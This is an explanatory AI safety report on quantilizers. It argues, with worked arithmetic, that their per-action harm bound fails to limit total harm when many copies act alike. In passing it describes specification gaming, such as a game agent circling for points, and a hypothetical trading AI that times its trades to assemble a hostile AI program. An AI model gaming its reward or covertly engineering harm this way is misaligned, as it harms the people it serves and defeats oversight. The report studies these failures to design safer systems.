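# Why a cost bound on each action fails when harm depends on how many agents act alike

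## What does a quantilizer promise?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that limits how hard it pursues its goal. It picks at random among the better actions of a source its designers trust, usually human behaviour, instead of taking the action that scores best. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the design in a 2016 workshop paper. A theorem guarantees that the system's expected harm per action is at most a known multiple of the trusted source's, even if the designers left that kind of harm out of the goal. The theorem by itself covers only one action by one agent. If a hundred such agents act side by side, and the harm of an action depends on how many others take it, the total harm can grow by much more than that multiple.

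Quantilizers are designed to address the problem that people leave things out when they write a goal for a machine. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes some mild cases. A program that learned to play the racing game Coastrunners maximised its score by circling in one spot to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew large legs and fell over. Both did what the score rewarded. A more capable system with a more consequential goal could do real damage in the same way.

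An older remedy is satisficing, which means asking for a good enough result rather than the best one. Taylor et al. (2016) point out its weakness. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability may first consider a plan to make as many as is physically possible. That plan meets the target, and nothing in the instruction favours a more ordinary one. A quantilizer's preference for ordinary plans comes from the human source.

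### The definition

The agent chooses from a set of actions, A. The base distribution, γ, gives the probability γ(a) that the trusted source would take action a. The stated utility function, U, scores each action by the goal the designers wrote down. The cost function, c, gives the harm c(a) that action a does and that U does not include. Nobody knows c, but one could define c(a) as how much worse off action a leaves the operators, by their real values, than doing nothing would, or zero if it leaves them no worse off.

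A q-quantilizer, for some q between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by U and works down from the best until it has covered a share q of the base distribution's probability. It ignores everything below that cutoff and samples from what lies above it, in proportion to γ. Call the resulting distribution Q. Then:

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for an action wholly above the cutoff;
- Q(a) = 0 for an action wholly below it;
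- an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains.

"The top tenth" here means a tenth of the probability, not a tenth of the actions on the list. If humans nearly always do the same thing, the top tenth may consist of many rare actions or of part of the common action's probability.

At q = 1 there is no cutoff, so Q equals γ and the agent imitates its source. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent comes closer to a maximiser, and in the limit it takes the best-scoring action to which γ gives nonzero probability. The designer's choice of q determines how far the agent may depart from human habit in pursuit of U.

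### The bound

For every non-negative cost function, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. We can call this guarantee the per-action bound.

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

E_Q[c] is the average cost of an action drawn from Q, E_γ[c] is the same average for the base distribution, and the sums run over all actions. The first line follows from the definition because the two sides are equal for actions above the cutoff, the left side is zero for actions below it, and the action straddling the cutoff gets at most its full share. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

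Since the proof never uses the values of c, the designers do not have to guess what they forgot.

Suppose a delivery firm wants an agent to choose routes, and the stated utility is minutes saved. One route is a shortcut down a narrow residential street. Using it bothers the residents, a cost the firm didn't think to include in the utility. The numbers are invented, and we measure this hidden cost in minutes too so we can compare it with the time saved.

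| Route | Human probability γ | Minutes saved U | Hidden cost c | Probability under Q, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Back roads | 0.04 | 9 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ring road | 0.10 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Usual route | 0.85 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Human drivers take the shortcut or the back roads with a total probability of 0.05, so half of the ring road's 0.10 fills the rest of the top tenth. Human drivers save 5.41 minutes on average at a hidden cost of 0.05. The quantilizer saves 8.1 minutes at a hidden cost of 0.5, exactly ten times the human figure, so the bound can be tight. A maximiser always takes the shortcut and saves 10 minutes at a hidden cost of 5. After subtracting the hidden cost, the net benefit is 5.36 for the human drivers, 5 for the maximiser and 7.6 for the quantilizer.

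If the shortcut has a cost of 50 instead of 5, the bound still holds, at a ratio of ten. But the quantilizer's net result falls to 3.1, against 4.91 for the drivers, so the firm would have done better to copy them. The theorem limits only a ratio, so how much protection it gives depends on how much harm the humans were already doing.

### Why no other policy does better

The converse of Taylor's result also holds. If a policy meets the bound for every non-negative cost function, it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

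To see why, suppose P(a*) > γ(a*)/q for some action a*. Choose the cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, while P's is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q and so violates the bound. If γ(a*) is zero, choose instead any cost function that is positive at a* and zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is then zero and P's is positive, so P's expected cost exceeds every multiple of the base distribution's.

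So a policy that is safe in this sense can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes stated utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The converse also rules out the alternative of adding a bonus for human-likeness to the utility function and maximising the sum. An agent built that way usually settles on one action and takes it every time. When there are very many finely graded actions, each has a base probability close to zero, and Carey shows that the agent's hidden loss then has no limit. A quantilizer avoids this by keeping its choice of action random.

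### What the proof takes as given

The second line of the proof multiplies both sides of an inequality by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is not negative. This condition matters because human actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose humans have a 0.01 probability of taking an action that does 100 units of hidden harm, and the same probability of taking another that does 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden effect of these two actions is zero. If the stated utility puts the harmful action in the top tenth and the beneficial one below it, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action one time in ten and never takes the beneficial one, so it does 10 units of hidden harm on average.

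Carey calculates that if the hidden benefit of any action is at most b, a guarantee remains, but it is weaker by (1/q − 1)·b, or nine times b at q = 0.1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have an upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

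The proof also treats the cost as a fixed function of one action. The same number c(a) appears on both sides of the inequality, weighted on one side by how likely the quantilizer is to take the action and on the other by how likely humans are to take it. In the delivery example, the shortcut has a cost of 5 no matter who takes it or what other vehicles are doing. An "action" can be of any size, and Carey's experiments treat a whole policy for playing a game as one action, but the bound then applies to the whole policy. It does not automatically extend to an agent that quantilizes afresh at every step, or to several agents that each quantilize separately.

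The bound is also of little use unless the base distribution's expected cost is small. This is an empirical question that no theorem settles, so someone has to check it or take it on trust. Carey makes it an explicit condition, calling demonstrations "k-adequate" if their expected hidden loss is no more than k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then get them right in the demonstration. If the demonstrations are k-adequate and hidden effects are never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected stated utility minus k/q.

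That is plausible for mistakes that human demonstrators routinely avoid, but less so for those they often make or cannot see. In their 2016 overview, Taylor and her co-authors identify the main problem with the design as the difficulty of finding a distribution whose top one percent will usually solve the task while a random draw from the whole remains safe. If humans almost never manage the task, q has to be tiny, which makes 1/q enormous.

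Carey also tested the method on three simulated control tasks. In a version of the Atari game Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's own score, and a hidden penalty applied whenever the ball was trapped between two bumpers, where it can score points indefinitely. The quantilizer imitated only the highest-scoring share of 380 recorded human games. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true measure than agents that maximised the stated reward. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better than a plain imitator in a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Those two included pinball, the only task for which the theorem gives a guarantee. Carey notes that a gap between the guarantee and the results could arise because a trained network only approximates Q, or because it learns from a sample of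 human play rather than the full distribution.

### Why the idea still matters

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than something one could build, but a close relative of it is widely used to train language models. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, reinforcement learning pushes the model toward a reward while a penalty keeps it near a "base policy" that only predicts text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs.

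Every q-quantilizer stays within a KL divergence of log(1/q) from its base, as derived here. The ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is never more than 1/q, so its logarithm is never more than log(1/q), and the KL divergence is the average of that logarithm under Q. A KL limit of the same size does not guarantee the per-action bound, because the average can stay small even if a few unlikely outputs become many times likelier.

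Cohen and colleagues warn of a problem with base models that learn to imitate people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to things those people would never do, because it has not seen enough data to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. A quantilizer with a learned base distribution γ would be vulnerable to the same problem, because its guarantee is relative to γ, not to the people γ imitates.

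The example Taylor used to introduce the problem raises a different difficulty, which remains even if γ perfectly records human conduct. The abstract of her paper describes a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. She meant it as a warning about a single powerful system with an incomplete goal. But a market can also crash because many traders sell at once, even if none of them is large enough to move the price much alone. An order to sell a thousand shares may do almost nothing on a quiet afternoon, but the same order can add to a collapse when thousands of others are selling, so it has no single c(a) to put into the proof.

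## What goes wrong when an action's cost depends on how many others take it?

The cost function needs a second input to cover cases like the sell order. Let c(a, m) be the cost of action a when m is the distribution of the other agents' actions, meaning how many of them take each action. The load of an action or resource is the number of agents that take or use it, and a cost is population-dependent if it changes with the load.

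Taylor's theorem still holds for such a cost. Once m has a definite value, c(a, m) is an ordinary non-negative function of a, and the proof goes through as before:

Σ Q(a)·c(a, m) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a, m) for every m.

If the other agents choose at random, we first average c(a, m) over their choices, which again leaves one number for each action. This works only if the agents choose independently, which copies of one system may not do.

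The same m appears on both sides, so the inequality compares a quantilizer with a human acting in the same crowd. If everyone else in the crowd is a quantilizer, that human is the only one in it. But people who trust human behaviour have seen humans acting among other humans.

### Congestion among a hundred agents

A standard model in game theory for costs of this kind is the congestion game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) describes these as games in which each player picks a combination of items from a common set, and the payoff from each item depends on how many players picked it. For example, the items might be stretches of road that combine to form a route.

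*Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) studies the version closest to a population of quantilizers. In a Bernoulli congestion game, each player independently takes part with a fixed probability and otherwise stays out at no cost. If all n players have the same probability p, the number who take part follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The game is not about AI, and the calculations below that apply it to quantilizers are this report's own.

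Here, 100 agents can each use the residential shortcut from the delivery example. As before, a human driver uses it with probability 0.01 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses it with probability 0.1. This time the hidden cost is congestion. Each user bears a cost equal to the total number of users, so a lone van bears a cost of 1 and ten vans bear a cost of 10 each. No other action has a hidden cost.

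Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, write the expected cost to a player who uses a resource as E[c(1 + Z)], where Z is the number of other users. Here c(k) = k, so the expected cost is 1 plus the average of Z. Among 99 humans that average is 0.99, and among 99 quantilizers it is 9.9. Multiplying by the agent's own probability of using the shortcut gives its expected cost:

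| Agent | Among 99 humans | Among 99 quantilizers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.01 × 1.99 = 0.0199 | 0.01 × 10.9 = 0.109 |
| Quantilizer | 0.1 × 1.99 = 0.199 | 0.1 × 10.9 = 1.09 |

In either crowd, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly ten times the human's, as the theorem allows. But replacing a hundred human drivers with a hundred quantilizers raises the cost per agent from 0.0199 to 1.09, about 55 times as much. The agent's own behaviour accounts for a factor of 10, and the change of crowd multiplies that by about 5.5.

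With n agents and a human probability of p, the ratio is

(1/q) · (1 + (n − 1)·p/q) / (1 + (n − 1)·p).

For a single agent this equals 1/q, or 10. As n grows it tends to 1/q², or 100.

So the theorem still holds, but its reference point has moved from 0.0199 to 0.109, and the theorem doesn't limit how far it can move. A firm could easily overlook this change. Suppose it studies its human drivers and finds an expected hidden loss of 0.0199. In Carey's terms, the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0.0199, and the firm plans for a loss of k/q, or 0.199 per agent. The actual loss is more than five times that, because the firm's k was correct only for a crowd that no longer exists.

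Even the 0.109 figure assumes a slightly unrealistic driver, who keeps the habits of a human crowd while surrounded by quantilizers. A real driver who found ten vans in a narrow street would probably take another route next time. The base distribution γ doesn't include that adjustment because it records what people did under the old conditions.

The danger comes from costs that rise with the load. If a cost instead falls as the load rises, the reference point moves in the helpful direction. Suppose the first van down the street wakes the residents, later vans add nothing, and the users share that single cost equally. The total expected cost is then the probability that at least one van comes. It rises from 0.63 with human drivers to almost 1 with quantilizers, an increase of less than 60%, while the per-action bound would have allowed a tenfold one.

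### The harm an agent bears and the harm it does

The table shows the cost each agent bears. But the cost function in the quantilizer theorem is supposed to measure the harm an action does, and an extra van on a crowded street also delays the others. Meir and Parkes show in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?* that when x agents use a resource, the latest arrival has added (x − 1)·[c(x) − c(x − 1)] to the others' costs. With c(x) = x, this is x − 1, or one unit for each of the others.

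If we count both an agent's own delay and the delay it adds to others, a user with Z companions has a cost of 1 + 2Z. The expected cost per agent is then 0.0298 in the human population and 2.08 in the quantilizer population. This raises the ratio from 55 to about 70, and it still tends to 100 as the population grows.

This way of counting correctly measures what would change if one agent stayed at home, but it gives the wrong total because it counts the delay between any two users twice. To measure the harm of a whole population, it is safer to multiply the load by the cost per user, which is how Meir and Parkes define social cost. The total expected cost is 1.99 for a hundred human drivers and 109 for a hundred quantilizers.

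### Why the proof does not carry over

The proof of the per-action bound requires expected cost to be linear in the agent's distribution. It is linear when m is fixed, so if an agent becomes ten times as likely to take an action, that action contributes ten times as much to the agent's expected cost. But when every agent follows the same distribution, changing it changes both the agent's own choice and the number of others who act the same way. If each agent uses the shortcut with probability r, the expected cost per agent is r·(1 + (n − 1)·r), or r + (n − 1)·r². With n = 100, going from r = 0.01 to r = 0.1 raises the first term tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the second a hundredfold, from 0.0099 to 0.99. The cap Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q still holds for every agent, but if it allows r to rise tenfold, it allows r² to rise a hundredfold.

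Mathematicians who study very large populations distinguish mean field games from mean field control. In a mean field game, each agent seeks its best strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. In mean field control, all agents share one strategy, and *Mean Field Games and Applications* (2020) points out that changing it also changes the distribution of the population. The two problems generally have different solutions even when the costs are the same, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021). The quantilizer theorem holds the other agents' strategies fixed, as in a mean field game. A firm that installs the same quantilizer in a hundred vans chooses a shared strategy, so it faces the control problem.

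The best-known measure of inefficiency in congestion games is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when selfish players settle into their worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest total a central planner could achieve. For costs that rise in a straight line with the load, Cominetti and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most 4/3 in any Bernoulli congestion game where the participation probability is 1/4 or less. The bound rises to 5/2 as the probability approaches 1.

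Both 0.01 and 0.1 are below 1/4, so the 4/3 bound applies at either probability. But it doesn't limit the 55-fold increase, because moving from humans to quantilizers changes the probability of taking part. The ratio compares selfish players with a planner who faces the same participation probabilities, so it measures only how badly the players choose among routes once they take part.

### Crowding onto the same actions

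Two separate changes raise the load. One is concentration: agents with the same ranking crowd onto the same top actions.

In the delivery example, a hundred human drivers put on average 1 van on the shortcut, 4 on the back roads, 10 on the ring road and 85 on the usual route. A hundred quantilizers with q = 0.1 put on average 10 on the shortcut, 40 on the back roads, 50 on the ring road and none on the usual route. They all discard the same nine-tenths of human behaviour, so all hundred vans are spread over the routes in the remaining tenth.

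The harm here arises because all the agents share one ranking. Suppose instead that the hundred agents belong to ten groups of ten, each group with its own stated utility, and that the groups' top tenths do not overlap and together cover everything humans do. Then the shortcut is in only one group's top tenth. That group's ten members each use it with probability 0.1, and the other ninety agents never do. The expected load is therefore 1, the same as for human drivers, even though every agent is still a 0.1-quantilizer. Real stated utilities would rarely divide up so neatly, but varied goals give a population some of this protection, which a hundred copies of one system lack.

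Concentration is not always harmful either. Suppose each user of any of the four delivery routes bore a cost equal to the number of users on that route. The total expected cost would be about 7,369 for the human drivers and 4,258 for the quantilizers, because nearly all the humans crowd onto one route. The quantilizers do worse only if the actions they favour have less capacity than the ones they abandon. That seems likely for roads, since planners tend to build for the traffic they expect, and a residential street that normally carries one van a morning may not be built for ten. It would have to be checked in other settings.

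Players in most congestion games notice the crowd and spread out. Milchtaich's 1996 paper describes an experiment in which a biologist fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves between the halves in proportion to the food arriving at each end, so that no fish could eat faster by moving. The fish responded to congestion because it reduced their own meals. But a quantilizer whose stated utility omits congestion ranks a full shortcut as highly as an empty one.

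Designers could put the agent's own delay into the stated utility. This would help, because the shortcut would drop down the ranking as it filled, but the delay to everyone else would remain a hidden cost. *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2002) gives an example that shows how much this can matter even when drivers judge their own delay perfectly. At each of a journey's two stages, drivers choose between two roads. When a share x of all drivers use a road, the trip along it takes 1 + 4x minutes if it is the first road and 6 + x if it is the second. The first road never takes more than 5 minutes and the second takes at least 6, so everyone chooses the first at both stages and the journey takes 10 minutes. If 30% of drivers took the second road at both stages, the average journey would take 9.1 minutes. But the journey would take those drivers 12.6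 minutes, so no driver has a reason to be one of them.

### More agents than there were humans

The load also rises if more agents do the task than humans ever did. The base distribution does not record how many humans did it, although the harm observed in the past also depended on that number.

The problem arises even with pure imitation (q = 1), where the per-action bound limits the agent's expected cost to that of a human in the same crowd. Suppose the firm replaces its 100 drivers with 1,000 perfect imitators on the same streets. Each uses the shortcut with probability 0.01, so the expected load is 10, the same as for 100 quantilizers with q = 0.1.

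| Population | Probability of use | Expected load | Expected cost per agent | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0199 | 1.99 |
| 100 quantilizers, q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 | 109 |
| 1,000 imitators, q = 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1099 | 109.9 |
| 1,000 quantilizers, q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10.09 | 10,090 |

Each imitator behaves exactly like a human driver and bears about 5.5 times the cost. Ten times as many agents therefore do 55 times as much harm in total. They would do only ten times as much if the harm were additive, meaning a sum of separate costs each fixed by one action alone. Raising q as a precaution reduces the concentration, but the effect of size remains even at q = 1.

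Residents watching the street would find it hard to tell the imitators from the hundred quantilizers, because they would see about ten vans either way, with much the same variation from day to day. Cominetti and colleagues prove that when many players each take part with a small probability, the load at equilibrium approaches a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events. They also show traffic counts from a road in Dublin that fit this distribution well. In the example, both loads are close to a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the variance is 9.9 for the imitators and 9 for the quantilizers.

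Population size doesn't matter if the resource grows with the population. Suppose the city widens its streets in proportion to the number of vans, so that a user's cost depends only on the share of agents using the shortcut. A thousand imitators then do no more harm per agent than a hundred humans, because the expected share is 0.01 in both cases. Concentration still matters. In a very large population the share is close to its average, so the expected cost per agent is 0.01 × 0.01 for humans and 0.1 × 0.1 for quantilizers, which is a hundred times as much.

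When the resource stays the same, the two changes compound. A thousand quantilizers put an expected load of 100 vans on a street that used to carry one, and their total expected cost is about 5,000 times that of the original hundred drivers.

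## How much larger can the harm of a whole population be?

A hundred quantilizers bear 55 times the congestion cost of a hundred human drivers. That factor applies to a cost that rises linearly with the load, and other kinds of harm have other factors. To find the largest factor for each kind, we replace N humans with N q-quantilizers and let every agent choose independently. We also assume that an extra agent taking the harmful action never reduces the harm. Nobody seems to have published a list of these factors, so we derive them here, partly from published theorems.

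### A human crowd contains a smaller crowd of quantilizers

Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, the product q·Q(a) is at most γ(a). We can therefore subtract qQ from the base distribution and never go below zero. What remains adds up to 1 − q, and dividing it by 1 − q gives another probability distribution, R:

γ = qQ + (1 − q)R.

R describes the human behaviour that the quantilizer discards. In the delivery example, R describes a driver who takes the usual route about 94% of the time and the ring road otherwise.

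The identity means that a human behaves like someone who tosses a biased coin, acting as a quantilizer would with probability q and otherwise drawing an action from R. No real driver does this, but the probabilities are the same, so the expected harm is too. At q = 0.1, a hundred humans are equivalent to a crowd in which about ten, chosen at random, are quantilizers.

Now compare the two populations agent by agent. Let S be the set of agents that take the harmful action when all N are quantilizers. Give each agent a coin, and let those who toss tails choose again from R. The result is a human population. Members of S who tossed heads still take the harmful action. Some of the agents who chose again may take it too, but by assumption they can't reduce the harm. If S(q) is the random subset of S that keeps each member with probability q, then

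expected harm from humans ≥ expected harm from S(q).

So the question is how much of the harm survives when each actor stays with a probability of only q. The answers differ enormously:

| Kind of harm | Largest growth | At q = 0.1 | Growth in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/q | 10 | 10 |
| Each extra actor adds no more than the one before | 1/q | 10 | 1.6, if one van is enough to wake the street |
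| Cost per user grows as the power d of the load | 1/qᵈ⁺¹ | 100 for d = 1 | 55 |
| Needs k agents to act together | 1/qᵏ | 10¹⁰ for k = 10 | about 7 million |
| Any function of all N choices | 1/qᴺ | 10¹⁰⁰ for N = 100 | 10¹⁰⁰, if all hundred vans must come |

### Harm that adds up or levels off

If each member of S does a separate harm, each of those harms survives with probability q. On average, a share q of the total harm survives, so quantilizers do at most 1/q times as much harm as humans. The per-action bound therefore extends to a whole population when harm is additive.

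It also extends to harm with diminishing increments, which mathematicians call submodular. *Stochastic Monotone Submodular Maximization with Queries* (Maehara and Yamaguchi, 2019) defines a function f of sets as submodular if f(X) + f(Y) ≥ f(X ∪ Y) + f(X ∩ Y) for all sets X and Y. Equivalently, a new member adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, the first leak of a password does most of the damage.

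Buchbinder, Feldman and Schwartz (2014), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, quote a lemma from earlier work that settles this case. If a random subset A(p) keeps each member of A with probability p, then

E[f(A(p))] ≥ (1 − p)·f(∅) + p·f(A).

Harm is zero when nobody acts, so f(∅) = 0. Setting p = q then shows that at least a share q of the harm remains.

To see why, we can add the members of S one at a time, so that the total harm is the sum of what each member adds. If we then remove members at random, each one that stays has no more members before it than it did originally, so it adds at least as much harm as before. Each member stays with probability q, so on average it adds at least q times its original amount.

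The van that wakes the residents does this kind of harm, since later vans add nothing. The probability of a disturbance can't rise tenfold here because human drivers already wake the residents on most mornings. If each human took the shortcut with probability 0.0001 and each quantilizer with probability 0.001, the probability of a disturbance would rise from about 0.00995 to 0.0952, or 9.6 times.

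This kind of harm is also fairly insensitive to correlation between agents' choices. If each agent's own probabilities stay fixed, correlation can make the expected harm at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.6, times what it would be if the agents chose independently. *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022) cites this bound for submodular functions.

### Harm that needs several agents at once

Threshold harm behaves very differently. Suppose certain groups of agents can cause the harm if all their members act, and every such group includes k or fewer agents who could cause it by themselves. If the quantilizers in S cause the harm, then S contains a group of at most k agents who can cause it. All of them remain after the coin tosses with probability at least qᵏ. So replacing the humans with quantilizers multiplies the probability of the harm by at most 1/qᵏ.

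*Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman, 2013) proves a general theorem about random sets that implies the same limit when every agent acts with the same probability p. It shows that the probability of such an event, divided by pᵏ, never rises as p rises, so a tenfold rise in p makes the event at most 10ᵏ times as likely.

Their proof counts the agents that are pivotal, meaning that the event has happened and would not have happened without them. A pivotal agent must belong to every group that could have caused the event on its own, so there are never more than k pivotal agents. An older result, the Margulis–Russo lemma, then links this count to the effect of p:

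p · (rate of change of the event's probability with p) = expected number of pivotal agents.

Nobody is pivotal when the event doesn't happen, so the expected number of pivotal agents is at most k times the event's probability. A 1% rise in p therefore raises that probability by at most about k%, and many such rises compound into the factor of 10ᵏ.

Suppose the residential street jams if at least k of the hundred vans use it. The number of vans follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

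| Vans needed, k | Jam with human drivers | Jam with quantilizers | Growth | Limit, 1/qᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.99997 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.9997 | 3.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.998 | 12.6 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.0034 | 0.976 | 284 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.000000076 | 0.549 | about 7 million | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0020 | about 8 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ |

With a threshold of ten vans, human drivers who set out once a day would jam the street about once in 36,000 years. The quantilizers would jam it on more than half of days. If each jam wasted 100,000 minutes in total, the expected daily loss would be 0.008 minutes for the human drivers and about 55,000 minutes for the quantilizers. A firm that relied on the per-action bound might multiply the human figure by ten and plan for a daily loss of 0.08 minutes.

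Growth alone is a poor guide to danger, though. It is far larger at a threshold of 20 vans than at 10, but the quantilizers reach 20 only about once in 500 days. The most worrying thresholds, roughly 5 to 12 vans in this example, are high enough that humans almost never reach them but low enough that quantilizers often do.

The growth also stays well below its limit at every threshold in the table. Friedgut and colleagues note that growth reaches the limit in their theorem when only one group can cause the event. If ten particular vans all had to be on the street, the probability would rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, matching the limit of a factor of 10¹⁰. When any ten of a hundred vans are enough, many different groups can cause the jam, so the probability gets close to 1 and has little room left to grow. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a harm that humans already cause with probability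 0.01 can become at most 100 times as likely.

If the threshold for a jam is always 5% of the agents, a larger population is safer with human drivers and more dangerous with quantilizers, because the share of vans stays closer to its average. Among 100 agents, the threshold is five vans, and the probability of a jam rises from 0.0034 with human drivers to 0.976 with quantilizers. Among 1,000 agents, the threshold is 50 vans. Human drivers reach it with a probability of less than one in a billion billion, while quantilizers are almost certain to reach it.

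Friedgut and Kalai proved a general theorem of this kind, which *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) restates. It applies when additional actors never prevent the outcome and all agents play equivalent roles. As the number of agents grows, the outcome goes from very unlikely to almost certain over an ever narrower range of individual probabilities. If the human and quantilizer probabilities lie on opposite sides of that range, the outcome is very unlikely under one and almost certain under the other. If k stays fixed as the population grows, however, the factor can't exceed 1/qᵏ.

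### Why congestion falls in between

We can treat congestion as a sum of many small threshold harms. If X agents use the street and each suffers a harm of Xᵈ, the total harm is Xᵈ⁺¹. For a whole number d, this is the number of lists of d + 1 users, with repeats allowed. Each possible list of d + 1 agents therefore adds one unit of harm when everyone on it uses the street. A list contains at most d + 1 different agents, so its contribution can grow by a factor of at most 1/qᵈ⁺¹, and the same limit applies to the sum.

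With d = 1, each list is a pair of agents. The part of the congestion cost that grew tenfold comes from pairs that contain the same agent twice, and the part that grew a hundredfold comes from pairs of different agents.

If the cost per user rises with the square of the load (d = 2), the expected total rises from 4.94 to 1,277, a factor of about 259. The limit of this factor is 1,000, but small populations stay well below it because many of the lists repeat a name, and the number of such lists grows more slowly. With 10,000 agents and the same individual probabilities, few of the lists that contribute repeat a name, and the factor is about 974.

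Replacing humans with quantilizers therefore does much more harm when delay rises more steeply with load. If delay rose with the fourth power of the load, the limiting factor at q = 0.1 would be 100,000.

### Harm that depends on the whole pattern

At the far end are harms that can depend in any way on what all N agents do. Independent choices multiply, so the probability that the quantilizers make a particular list of choices is at most 1/qᴺ times the probability that humans make it:

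Q(a₁)·…·Q(a_N) ≤ γ(a₁)·…·γ(a_N) / qᴺ.

Multiplying each list's probability by its harm and adding the results gives the factor 1/qᴺ. This argument doesn't need the assumption that extra actors never reduce the harm. The expected harm can rise by the full factor. If a disaster requires all hundred vans to take the shortcut, its probability rises from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

A harm that requires every agent to make the same choice can be too unlikely to matter, with a probability such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but such harms are common when the choice is to do nothing. Suppose a burst pipe does damage only if none of the hundred drivers who pass it reports it. Each human driver stops to report it with probability 0.05, so all of them ignore it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If quantilizers replace the human drivers, none of them stops, because stopping takes time and so falls below their cutoff. The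 damage becomes certain, about 169 times as likely as before, although each agent's probability of driving past has risen only from 0.95 to 1.

The benefit of drivers reporting faults was easy to miss, because one driver's reports have little effect when 99 other drivers report faults too. A firm that tested a single quantilizer among human drivers would therefore see almost no damage.

### Taylor's two games

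Taylor found the same multiplication in a September 2015 post listed on LessWrong's quantilization page. She considered one agent that acts repeatedly rather than many agents that each act once, but the arithmetic is the same as long as the choices are independent.

In her example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the two games as one choice, it picks a random pair from the top eighth of all pairs, those that sum to at least 1.5.

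Now suppose that all the hidden cost lies where both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64. Separate quantilization always produces one, so its expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. These pairs make up only an eighth of the pairs that joint quantilization chooses from, so its expected cost is 8 times that of the base distribution. Separate quantilization multiplies the expected cost by 1/q for each game, while joint quantilization multiplies it by 1/q only once.

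MIRI likewise lists repeated games among the settings in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Taylor next considered what would make separate quantilization acceptable. Suppose the cost of two actions is always a sum, c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂), where c′ is the same non-negative function for both. Then

E_Q[c] = 2·E_Q[c′] ≤ (2/q)·E_γ[c′] = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

She called the requirement that a policy stay within the factor 1/q for all such sums the additive cost constraint. Separate quantilization satisfies it.

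### A million trades

Taylor warned that assuming additive costs may be dangerous, and gave a deliberately strange example. An AI system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. A computer elsewhere records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale. After a million trades, it runs the resulting file as a program.

Suppose the system times its sales so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI. All the harm comes from the order of the trades, since no individual trade does any. But the base distribution makes each trade half the time, so the system is never more than twice as likely to make it. Under the additive assumption, the system would therefore seem at most twice as harmful as trading at random.

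The true factor follows from the limit for arbitrary patterns, with q = 1/2. If the program fills all million places in the file, random trading produces the program with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the system produces it with certainty. The system therefore multiplies the expected harm by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

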